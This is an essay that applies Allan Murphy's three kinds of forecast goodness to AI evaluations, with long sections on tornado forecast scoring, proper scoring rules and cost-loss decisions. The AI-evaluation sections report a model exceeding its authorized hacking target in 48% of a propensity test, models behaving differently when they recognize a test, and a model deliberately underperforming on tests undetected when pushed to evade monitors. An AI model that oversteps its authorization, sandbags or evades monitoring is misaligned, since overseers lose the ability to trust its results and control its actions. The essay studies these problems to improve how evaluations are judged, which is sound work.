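# Consistency, quality and value: three ways an AI evaluation can be good

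## Three meanings of a good forecast, and what they mean for an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how much danger it poses. Companies evaluate their models before release, and governments, academics and independent testing groups also run evaluations. Many of these tests are meant to measure alignment, the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend and keeps to the limits they set. People can mean different things when they call such a test good. In 1993, the meteorologist Allan Murphy sorted out a similar confusion about what makes a weather forecast good.

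In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra and described a new test of how a model handles a difficult or impossible hacking task. The model has permission to attack one target, and the test measures whether it goes beyond that target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products. Astra did so in 0% of cases.

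This result could be good in three ways. OpenAI may have published what its researchers concluded, without shading the number or leaving out their doubts. Astra may overstep its bounds as rarely when customers use it as it did in the test. And the number may help someone make a decision, such as a bank considering whether to let Astra probe its network for weaknesses. Any one of these can be true when the others are not. For example, researchers can sincerely report a number that turns out to be wrong, and a correct number may not help people who have already made up their minds.

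### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, started from the fact that forecasters and the people who use forecasts disagree about which forecasts are good. He thought unclear ideas about goodness itself fed the disagreement, and he separated three kinds:

- Consistency is agreement between what forecasters judge to be true and what they forecast.
- Quality is agreement between the forecasts and what then happens.
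- Value is the benefit that decision-makers gain by using the forecasts, compared with deciding without them.

A weather forecast can have consistency, quality or value without the other two. Suppose a new forecaster misreads the local sea breeze, sincerely puts the chance of rain at 80% on days when it is nearer 20%, and publishes 80%. The forecast is consistent because it matches what the forecaster believes, but it is wrong, and farmers who put off haymaking because of it lose good days.

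A forecast can have quality without value. *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but tells people nothing they didn't already know. If the forecaster privately expects a storm but writes the usual "clear" to avoid an argument, the forecast also lacks consistency, because it doesn't match what the forecaster believes.

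The last case is fog at airports. According to the same guide, deliberately forecasting too much fog may be justified when missing a fog would have serious consequences. A forecaster who thinks the chance of fog is one in five but still forecasts "fog" is saying something he doesn't believe, and he is wrong on four such mornings in five. The airport may still do better than it would with no forecast.

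Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty when making and communicating forecasts is "an extreme form of inconsistency", one that generally does the greatest possible damage to quality and value as well. An airport told there is a 20% chance of fog can weigh that number against its own costs, and if it then decides to prepare for fog, it has lost nothing by hearing the probability. Consistency, quality and value are therefore distinct but connected. Murphy showed by example that the level of consistency affects both quality and value. He also noted that the link between quality and value is nonlinear. A forecast can improve on one measure of quality and become less valuable if that measure misses the aspect the user needs.

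Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, scored 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City. The human forecasters missed by 2.80°F on average, and a simple average of two computer-based forecasts missed by 3.04°F. The human forecasts were better in quality by about a quarter of a degree, but Brooks and Doswell could not say whether the difference had any value to users, because they had not studied them. They thought most people would not notice it, though small improvements can save a power company tens of thousands of dollars.

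They could say nothing about consistency, because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. They called it the only kind of goodness that is completely under the forecaster's control, and said it is difficult for others to verify. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) goes further and says that nobody can assess consistency directly, because the judgments exist only in the forecaster's mind. An outsider can still encourage consistency, for instance by using proper scoring rules. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that forecasters get their best expected score under these rules by following their true beliefs.

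Other writers use "consistency" differently from Murphy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), it means that a forecaster's probabilities fit together, so that nobody can profit without risk by betting against them. A better name for that is coherence. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 30%, but publishes 60% for rain and 40% for no rain, is coherent but not consistent in Murphy's sense. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), which applies Murphy's scheme to AI models that predict the weather, adds steadiness over time as a further meaning. That suits a weather model, which has no private opinion to compare with its output. Only Murphy's meaning concerns whether a speaker is honest with the listener.

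### What counts as an AI evaluation

A capability test measures what a model can do. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks; OpenAI reported 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. A propensity evaluation, such as the test with the 48% and 0% results, measures what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. OpenAI makes the same distinction in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), writing that developers need to know how a model is likely to behave in real use as well as what it can do.

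*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is a propensity evaluation on a larger scale. It put 24 leading models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors in six categories, including honesty, safety and non-manipulation. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human judges, scored the responses. A model shows little by being honest when it has no reason to lie, so the scenarios give it reasons to behave badly. For example, telling the truth risks embarrassment, or deferring to a person means abandoning a goal.

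In a risk report, a developer gathers test results, describes its safeguards and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, does part of this. It argues from test results that Astra is better aligned than Sol, that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Each step from result to conclusion can be disputed. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review of the card, objects that OpenAI treats some of Astra's "better aligned" behavior as good news when it may be a warning sign.

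One success in a capability test can show that a model is able to do something. A propensity result concerns how often the model does it, so it looks much more like a forecast, and readers easily take it for one.

### What turns a score into a forecast

The forecast "a 30% chance of more than a millimeter of rain at Oklahoma City airport tomorrow" specifies an event, a place, a period and a probability. Anyone with the gauge reading can check afterward whether that much rain fell. For an AI model, the counterpart of the place is a population of uses, meaning which customers use the model, what they do with it, and with which tools and safeguards. An evaluation score becomes a forecast once someone has stated the event, the population of uses, the period and the probability.

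The 0% for Astra falls well short of that. The event is clear enough: going beyond the authorized target. But the uses are test cases that OpenAI constructed, no period is specified, and the 0% describes only what happened in the test, without giving a probability for what will happen next. A forecast might be that, of the security-testing sessions customers run with Astra between October and December 2026, fewer than one in 10,000 will include an attack on a system outside the authorized target. That figure is invented, but in January somebody could check it by counting the sessions that included such an attack. This would give the realized rate, which is how often the behavior occurs once the model is in use.

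OpenAI's system card warns that error rates on one set of benchmarks do not represent average traffic, because the company built the benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly. It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The launch announcement is less careful, using the 0% to support the statement that users can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". That is a claim about use, and it gave readers some encouragement to treat the number as a forecast.

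Some researchers do state the parts of a forecast. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has forecasters estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model (training it further) on a given dataset will produce a statistically significant rise in a given failure, compared with the same model before fine-tuning. The benchmark combines 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and each outcome is a yes or a no, so a forecaster can turn out to be wrong. But a multiple-choice test decides each outcome, so the forecaster is only predicting another test result, and the model may behave differently with users.

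OpenAI has come closer to forecasting actual use. Before releasing a new model, it replays past conversations with the model and uses the answers to estimate how often unwanted behaviors will appear after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the method got the direction of change right 92% of the time for behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Unlike the 0% figure, the 92% measures quality in Murphy's sense.

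The population of uses needs the most care of the four parts, because a model seldom works alone. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes an experiment with a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. The same scaffold raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score on it unchanged. The paper recommends that evaluators report the configuration they tested and state which claims about deployment their evidence supports. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats any behavioral test as evidence only about the conditions it covers. Taken strictly, that would also rule out weather forecasting, since every forecast extrapolates beyond the data. Meteorologists justify this by checking how their earlier forecasts turned out.

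### The model and the evaluator as speakers

In a weather office, the same person makes a judgment and states it. In an AI evaluation, statements come from both the model under test and the evaluator (the person or body that runs the test and publishes a conclusion), so consistency can fail in either.

A model may tell a user something that conflicts with what it has worked out internally. It may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. OpenAI's results table labels the test behind the 0% a "honeypot", meaning a baited trap. If Astra could tell bait from a real system, the 0% would partly measure its caution around bait. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that when a model recognizes a test and acts on that recognition, its behavior in the test can stop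 being a guide to its behavior in deployment. The study adds that awareness does not always make a test unrepresentative. If the task itself makes the model suspicious, and users bring it the same tasks, it will be just as suspicious in deployment, so the test still represents what users get.

OpenAI draws a related distinction in the system card. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. In some of those cases it also acts on that thought in a way that undermines the result, and only those cases corrupt a score. But OpenAI can count only what the model writes down, and it found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected.

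Murphy's terms don't quite fit a propensity evaluation. The model is partly the forecaster and partly the weather, but unlike the weather, it can behave differently because it is being observed. Acting differently under test is not strictly a gap between a judgment and a report. The harm is much the same, though, because the evaluator sees behavior that doesn't represent what the model would do elsewhere.

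The evaluator may publish something other than what it concludes. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra announcement from launch day. Until shortly after 3 p.m., the announcement gave the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes false claims, as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. it gave 2%, and Sol's rate had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's before the edit and nearly five times after it. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". That is very nearly Murphy's definition of consistency, so if the explanation is right, the edit made the announcement more consistent. Outsiders can see both numbers, but they cannot see which one OpenAI's researchers believed. Brooks and Doswell had the same difficulty with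 their forecasters.

Pressure on an evaluator can be quite ordinary. *What Is a 'Good' Estimate?*, an article in Communications of the ACM that applies Murphy's scheme to software projects, describes managers under intense pressure to lower their honest estimates, and estimators who lower them in advance to avoid trouble. A company that tests a model it is about to sell is in a similar position. Its report can be inconsistent in Murphy's sense without stating a falsehood. If an evaluator privately expects a few failures but reports only a 0% failure rate, the report is inconsistent because it leaves out the uncertainty.

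Either failure can happen without the other. An evaluator can faithfully report what a model did even if the model tailored its behavior to the test, and can bury the result even if the model hid nothing.

### The value of a test and the usefulness of a model

An evaluation has value when somebody makes a better decision with it than without it. This is separate from how useful the evaluated model is. Astra, for example, is useful by any ordinary standard. Among many other things, it helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, when the best earlier bound was 240.

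Suppose a hospital would keep any AI agent away from patient records, whatever the tests showed. For that decision the 0% is worth nothing, even if it is accurate and Astra is a great help elsewhere in the building. Now suppose the hospital spends an afternoon on a rough test of a mediocre model, sees it delete files and cancels the purchase. That test was worth a lot, even though the model was of little use. Communications of the ACM similarly argues that estimates have no value apart from the decisions people make with them, and that a quick, rough estimate that stops a hopeless project can be worth more than an expensive one that justifies a marginal project.

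Evaluation results bear directly on some of OpenAI's decisions but not others. An Astra-class model must go through alignment evaluations before staff may use it internally, and the results can block that use. Yet despite Astra's good scores, the company still monitors all of its tool-using work for outside customers, at what it calls significant computing cost. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a decision to pause access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed.

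### How far the comparison with weather reaches

Murphy wrote about weather. Others have applied his scheme to electricity prices, software estimates and AI weather models, and *Wind Energy* (2013) applied it to wind power forecasts. The gap between quality and value also appeared in these settings. *Wind Energy* said it was unclear how better forecasts would lead to better decisions, especially when people use them badly. McGovern and colleagues observe that a forecast with low error has very little value if no one uses it.

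In all these fields, somebody eventually measures what was forecast, whether megawatts, prices, a delivery date or the temperature. Applying the scheme to alignment evaluations is an analogy, and only evidence about actual evaluations can show how well it holds. One reason to expect difficulty is that a deployed model's deception may leave no record that anybody recognizes, whereas a rain gauge records rain whether or not anyone predicted it. Meteorologists also issue forecasts every day and can score hundreds of them. Software estimators seldom get that chance, and neither do evaluators when a new model replaces their subject within months.

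## Scores that reward honest reports and measure accuracy

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. For each district, he stated whether conditions over the coming hours, usually eight, looked favorable or unfavorable for a tornado. He published his results in July, and more than 95% of his forecasts had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines the season's results in one table and describes the debate that followed.

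| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts (96.6%) were correct.

Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that the figure rested on a "serious fallacy". Somebody who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Finley did worse because his 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 hits.

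### Taking luck out of the tornado forecasts

Gilbert's remedy was to ignore the easy cases and count only the 28 + 72 + 23 = 123 in which a tornado was forecast, struck, or both. Finley's 28 hits are 0.228 of those. But 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would get 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits on average. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from both 28 and 123, and called the result, 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216, the ratio of success.

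In November the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible in some fraction of cases and guesses in the rest, and worked out what fraction would produce a table like Finley's. That fraction is the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted minus the share of cases without a tornado in which he predicted one, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

Gilbert's measure and Peirce's both give zero for never forecasting a tornado and one for perfect forecasting. Finley's forecasts score 0.216 on Gilbert's and 0.523 on Peirce's because the two measures treat false alarms very differently. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his score on Peirce's measure would have fallen only to 0.497, because it divides false alarms by the 2,752 cases without a tornado. His score on Gilbert's would have fallen to 0.130. Neither measure is wrong, because how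 much a false alarm should count depends on who has to act on it, which the table doesn't show.

Others doubted that any single number was enough. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle thought the real mistake was averaging two unlike kinds of prediction, and that correcting the average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Köppen preferred to look at what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his other forecasts. Finley could therefore tell dangerous conditions from safe ones rather well, which isn't apparent from comparing his score of 96.6% with the 98.2% he would have scored by always forecasting no tornado.

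The same problem affects any test of rare AI misbehavior that is scored by percentage correct. Suppose a monitoring tool reads 10,000 sessions in which an AI agent worked for customers, and the agent overstepped its permissions in 20 of them. The tool flags 50 sessions and is right about 15. It has made 35 false alarms and missed five cases, so it is 99.6% correct. A tool that never flags anything is 99.8% correct. On Gilbert's measure, the first tool scores 0.27 and the second scores zero. An evaluator who publishes all four counts, as in Finley's table, lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

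OpenAI found that its simulated deployments correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. To judge that number, a reader also needs to know how often a simple rule would have been right, such as guessing that every unwanted behavior becomes rarer in the new model.

The four counts are only as accurate as the observations behind them. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations, but he admitted that they didn't cover the territory and that the reports were incomplete. Some of his false alarms and some of his 2,680 correct negatives may have been tornadoes that nobody saw. Misbehavior by an agent that was neither predicted nor noticed would also be counted as a correct negative.

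### The Brier score

Finley had to forecast yes or no every time. A forecaster who can give a probability doesn't have to choose, but such forecasts can't be scored by counting how many were right and wrong, because a forecast of 30% is neither.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed that it is often easier for forecasters to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to work out the weather. They may therefore start "playing the system" and forecast something they don't expect. Brier wanted a score that would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction, and he found one for probability forecasts.

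The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70% gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The score for a season is the average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version also added the squared error for "no rain", so his own figures are double the modern ones.)

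Why does this score favor honesty? Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the probability that the forecaster reports. By the forecaster's own lights, the event happens with probability q, for a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, for a score of p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the belief, and the term (p − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting q. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

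The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper because no other report does as well as the honest one. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson use "hedging" for any report that differs from the forecaster's belief, which is broader than the everyday meaning. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely but announces that it will certainly stay dry is hedging in this sense, even though they sound bold.

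The score stops being proper if we leave out the squaring and use the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which statisticians call the absolute error. If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. With a belief of 0.3 this comes to 0.3 + 0.4p, so the honest report has an expected score of 0.42 and a report of zero has an expected score of 0.30. Since lower scores are better, a forecaster who thinks rain is 30% likely does best by reporting 0%. The best report is 0% for any belief below one half and 100% for any belief above it. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected score.

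This happens because absolute error is lowest for a forecaster who reports the median, the middle value of the possible outcomes. For an event with a chance below one half, the median outcome is that it doesn't happen. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows the same effect in forecasts of a number. It simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compares a statistician, who knows the process behind the price, with a pessimist, who forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97.

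An AI evaluator could be in the pessimist's position. Suppose she privately puts the chance of a serious failure this quarter at 3%, and her employer judges her forecasts by absolute error. Her expected error is 0.058 if she reports 3% and 0.03 if she reports no risk, so the scoring rewards her for lying even if nobody asks her to.

The logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a failure occurs, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who said 1% (0.98) from one who said 0% (1.00). On the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, the first forecaster gets 4.6 and the second gets an infinite penalty that no later success can offset. The difference matters most when outcomes are very rare.

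### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can't tell from a single average what went wrong. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. To compute them, one groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds how often the event occurred in each group. Here is a made-up season of 100 days, with rain on 30 of them.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
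|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 20% |

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of days with that forecast on which it rained. The forecaster was off by ten points on a fifth of the days and exactly right on the rest, so reliability is 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. A lower number is better, despite the name. A forecaster with a reliability of zero is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

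Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, so higher is better. It is the average squared gap between each group's share of rainy days and the overall share, which is 30% here. That gives 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

Uncertainty is the overall share of rainy days times the share of dry ones, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It reflects how hard the weather was to forecast, which the forecaster can't change. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.002 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.172. Scoring the 100 days one by one gives the same answer.

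Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who said 30% every day of that season would have been perfectly calibrated but would have helped nobody decide which day to hold a picnic. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle, but cannot add resolution. If rain follows only 70% of the 80% forecasts, one can read later 80% forecasts as 70%, but relabeling won't help if the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

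Finley's forecasts show the difference. If "tornado" meant 100% and "no tornado" meant 0%, his Brier score was 95 errors out of 2,803, or 0.034. This breaks down into a reliability of 0.019, a resolution of 0.003 and an uncertainty of 0.018. A forecaster who always gave every district the average chance of 1.8% would have scored 0.018, so Finley's result looks very poor. Almost all of the excess comes from reliability, and most of that from forecasting tornadoes with certainty when they followed only 28% of those forecasts. If he had said "28%" and "0.9%" instead, with the same knowledge of the weather, he would have scored 0.015 and beaten the constant forecast.

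Finley could not have known those two percentages in advance, and they varied a good deal over the season. Tornadoes followed 6 of his 43 tornado forecasts in March and 11 of 25 in April. Still, the arithmetic supports Murphy's complaint, described in the previous section, about forecasters who ignore uncertainty. Finley had useful information but lost most of the credit for it by stating it as a yes or a no.

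An evaluator who sorts AI models into "safe" and "unsafe" may be doing the same thing. Suppose the models she calls unsafe cause a serious incident 28% of the time and the ones she calls safe do so 0.9% of the time. Her test separates the models well, but her labels don't show how likely an incident is in either group.

### Skill and the choice of baseline

A Brier score of 0.172 means little by itself, since low scores are easy to get in a dry climate. Forecasters therefore report skill, the improvement over a simple baseline. The usual formula is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. In the made-up season, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster's skill was 1 − 0.172/0.21 = 0.18. A skill of zero is no better than the baseline, one is perfect, and a negative skill is worse than the baseline.

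Finley's forecasts had a skill of −0.90 against a constant forecast of 1.8%. With the labels changed to 28% and 0.9%, their skill would have been 0.142. Doolittle got the same figure in 1885 with his own measure. The figures match because, as Murphy shows, Doolittle's measure is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which for forecasts like these equals their skill after perfect recalibration.

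A forecaster's skill score depends partly on the choice of baseline. Brier worked through ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, which puts the forecaster's skill at 0.55. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times. If past records had suggested a 20% chance, the constant forecast would have scored 0.44, and the skill would have been 0.57. Brier was happy with this because a forecaster who recognizes that a period will be wetter than usual deserves some credit, even if he can't say which days will be wet.

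Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no score of the ordinary kind, an average over separate forecasts, can be both equitable and proper. An equitable score would remove the dependence on the baseline by treating all ignorant forecasters alike, so that always saying 10% is no better or worse than always saying 50%. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it rains on 30% of days. A strictly proper score has to make 30% her best report, but under an equitable score she can expect the same result whatever constant she reports, so she has no reason to report 30%.

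Jolliffe and Stephenson think properness is the property to keep, which seems right. The drawback is that saying a forecast "has skill" is incomplete until someone names the baseline. They suggest that forecasters should have to beat the best of all the unskilled forecasts, which is stricter than letting them choose a convenient one. For an AI evaluation, reasonable candidates would include the previous model's failure rate in use and a forecast of no change.

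Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they start from a proper score such as Brier's. If the baseline is the rate of rain in the season under test, the baseline's score depends on the outcomes too, and the penalty for an error on Monday depends on how the rest of the season turns out. A forecaster can sometimes gain from this by reporting a probability they don't believe. The gain becomes negligible over a large number of independent forecasts, and it doesn't arise if the baseline comes from other data. A weather service with thousands of forecasts can therefore ignore the problem, but an evaluator with only a dozen should fix the baseline before the results come in.

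### Forecasters who overstate the chance of rain

All this assumes that forecasters want a good score. Some want other things as well.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 rain forecasts that the American television network published on its website over 14 months for 42 places around the country. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones were not. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times.

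Overstating the chance of rain worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. If the true chance is 5.5%, the expected score is 0.052 for a forecast of 5.5% and 0.073 for a forecast of 20%. The journalist Nate Silver offered an explanation for the bias in an article that *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) excerpts at length. People don't mind much when a forecaster predicts rain and the day turns out fine, but they are furious when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecasts had no bias toward rain, "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), Silver calls the bias deliberate and says the company was willing to admit it.

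If so, this is a clear example of inconsistency in Murphy's sense, and it arose because the audience graded the forecasters by its own improper score.

The verification study, however, suggests a more mundane cause. Bickel and Kim worked closely with Rose to understand how the company made its forecasts. The human forecasters didn't set the probabilities directly. They changed a description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the numbers to match. The software treated everything up to 29% as a dry forecast, and Bickel and Kim suspected that it therefore handled all the low probabilities as nearly equivalent. If so, some of the 20% forecasts may not have expressed anybody's judgment. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that was content with a bias toward rain would have had little reason to fix its software. The 5.5% figure establishes that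 quality was poor at the low end, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, and the evidence about consistency comes from what Rose said.

Another of Silver's stories doesn't fit the Weather Channel's forecasts. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012), commercial forecasters rarely say 50%, because it sounds indecisive, and will "flip a coin" to choose between 40% and 60%. The Weather Channel did avoid 50% in its forecasts eight days ahead, giving 60% on 4,082 occasions and 50% on only 95. But forecasters flipping coins didn't cause this, because people rarely changed the forecasts for more than six days ahead, which came more or less straight from the computers. In the same-day forecasts, which people did change, 50% was more common than either 40% or 60%.

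Bickel and Kim credit the people who adjusted the forecasts with adding considerable skill, even though they also introduced the bias at the low end. Measured against always forecasting the average frequency of rain, same-day forecasts had a skill of 36%, while forecasts for eight days ahead, which people had not adjusted, had a skill of −12%.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a later and larger study by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, covered nearly 13 million forecasts from late 2008 to late 2010. In that period, the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the warm half of the year overstated the chance of rain by less than one percentage point on average, down from more than six in the earlier data. The government's National Weather Service, which Silver's book praises as "admirably well calibrated", understated the chance. Its next-day forecasts for the same season averaged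 19%, but it rained 22% of the time. Some of that gap may be an artifact, because the researchers counted blank forecasts as 0%, and the service leaves the chance blank when it is 0% and usually when it is 10%.

Yet the Weather Service had the higher skill, 0.36 to 0.33. Bickel and colleagues found that differences in skill came mostly from resolution and much less from reliability. The service's forecasts had a larger average bias but were better at telling wet days from dry ones, so comparing average bias alone would have favored the less skilled forecaster.

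Forecasters can also keep an audience happy by leaving out uncertainty. In April 1997 the Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold 52. Its past errors implied about a 35% chance that the river would top the levees. The service published only the 49-foot figure, and its forecasters later told researchers that they had left out the uncertainty because they were afraid the public would lose confidence in the forecast. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. Curry calls it a terrific forecast, within 10% of the actual height. That is a fair judgment of its accuracy, but the forecast was a badly incomplete report of what the service had reason to believe about the levees.

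Of the two cases, Grand Forks more closely resembles that of the AI evaluator who reports a 0% failure rate without mentioning her doubts.

### What a proper score cannot do

Gneiting and Raftery define a proper score in terms of a forecaster who is trying to get the best expected score. Take that forecaster away and the mathematics still holds, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to be honest. Brier saw this as well: he noted that a forecaster may simply choose to ignore the verification system. A proper score encourages honesty only if somebody scores the speaker and the speaker cares about the result. (With a language model, developers can supply the caring by training the model on the score.)

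A forecaster who cares about her score may still not care enough to report honestly. Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability worsens her expected score by the square of the difference between her report and her belief, which is tiny when the difference is small. An evaluator who believes there is a 5% chance of serious failure but reports 1% worsens her expected score by only 0.0016. That would hardly deter anyone whose company is about to launch a product. A stronger deterrent would require attaching large rewards or penalties to the score, or using a score that penalizes false confidence more heavily.

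A score does not measure whether forecasters reported what they believed. Suppose two forecasters both say 20% on the same days, and it rains on 5.5% of them. They get identical Brier scores, even if one sincerely believes the forecast and the other is overstating the chance of rain to spare picnickers disappointment. Dishonesty can even improve a score. If a forecaster wrongly believes the chance is 10% but says 30% to please his employer, and it rains on 30% of such days, he scores better than he would have by reporting his belief. A good record is therefore evidence of quality, but judging consistency requires other evidence, such as private notes made before the forecast or an insider's account.

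These limits are still mostly hypothetical for AI evaluation, because hardly anyone scores the evaluators. Their reports seldom state a probability to put into Brier's formula. Even if they did, scoring an evaluator properly would also require a count of what happened once the AI was in use, a baseline chosen in advance, and enough forecasts for luck to average out.

When the Weather Bureau tried the Brier score on some experimental rain forecasts, the forecasters at first objected. Brier thought most of the criticism came from forecasters who misunderstood the method or were disillusioned by how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

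## What a forecast is worth to the person who uses it

On a cold evening a highway department has to decide whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs money whether or not ice forms, but ice on untreated roads causes accidents and delays that cost far more. Richardson uses this example to introduce the cost-loss model in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The model quantifies value, the third of Murphy's kinds of goodness.

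### When to protect

Let C be the cost of gritting and L the loss if ice forms on untreated roads. Suppose the chance of ice tonight is q. Gritting costs C for certain. Leaving the roads alone costs L with probability q and nothing otherwise, which is qL on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper when C is less than qL, or when

q > C/L.

The department should grit the roads whenever the probability of ice exceeds its cost-loss ratio. If gritting costs $10,000 and an icy night costs $80,000, the ratio is 0.125, so the department should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%.

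That is close to a real figure. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios from studies of actual businesses: 0.125 for road gritting, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding whether to load extra fuel in case of bad weather at the destination. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, concentrates on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 when assessing severe weather forecasts. Users with ratios this low should often act even when the forecast probability of bad weather is below 50%.

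A user who waits for more certainty before acting can lose all the benefit of a forecast. Richardson's test of temperature forecasts six days ahead included a user for whom protection cost a tenth of the loss it would prevent. That user got 40% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have brought by acting when the probability reached 10%, but got none by waiting until it passed 50%.

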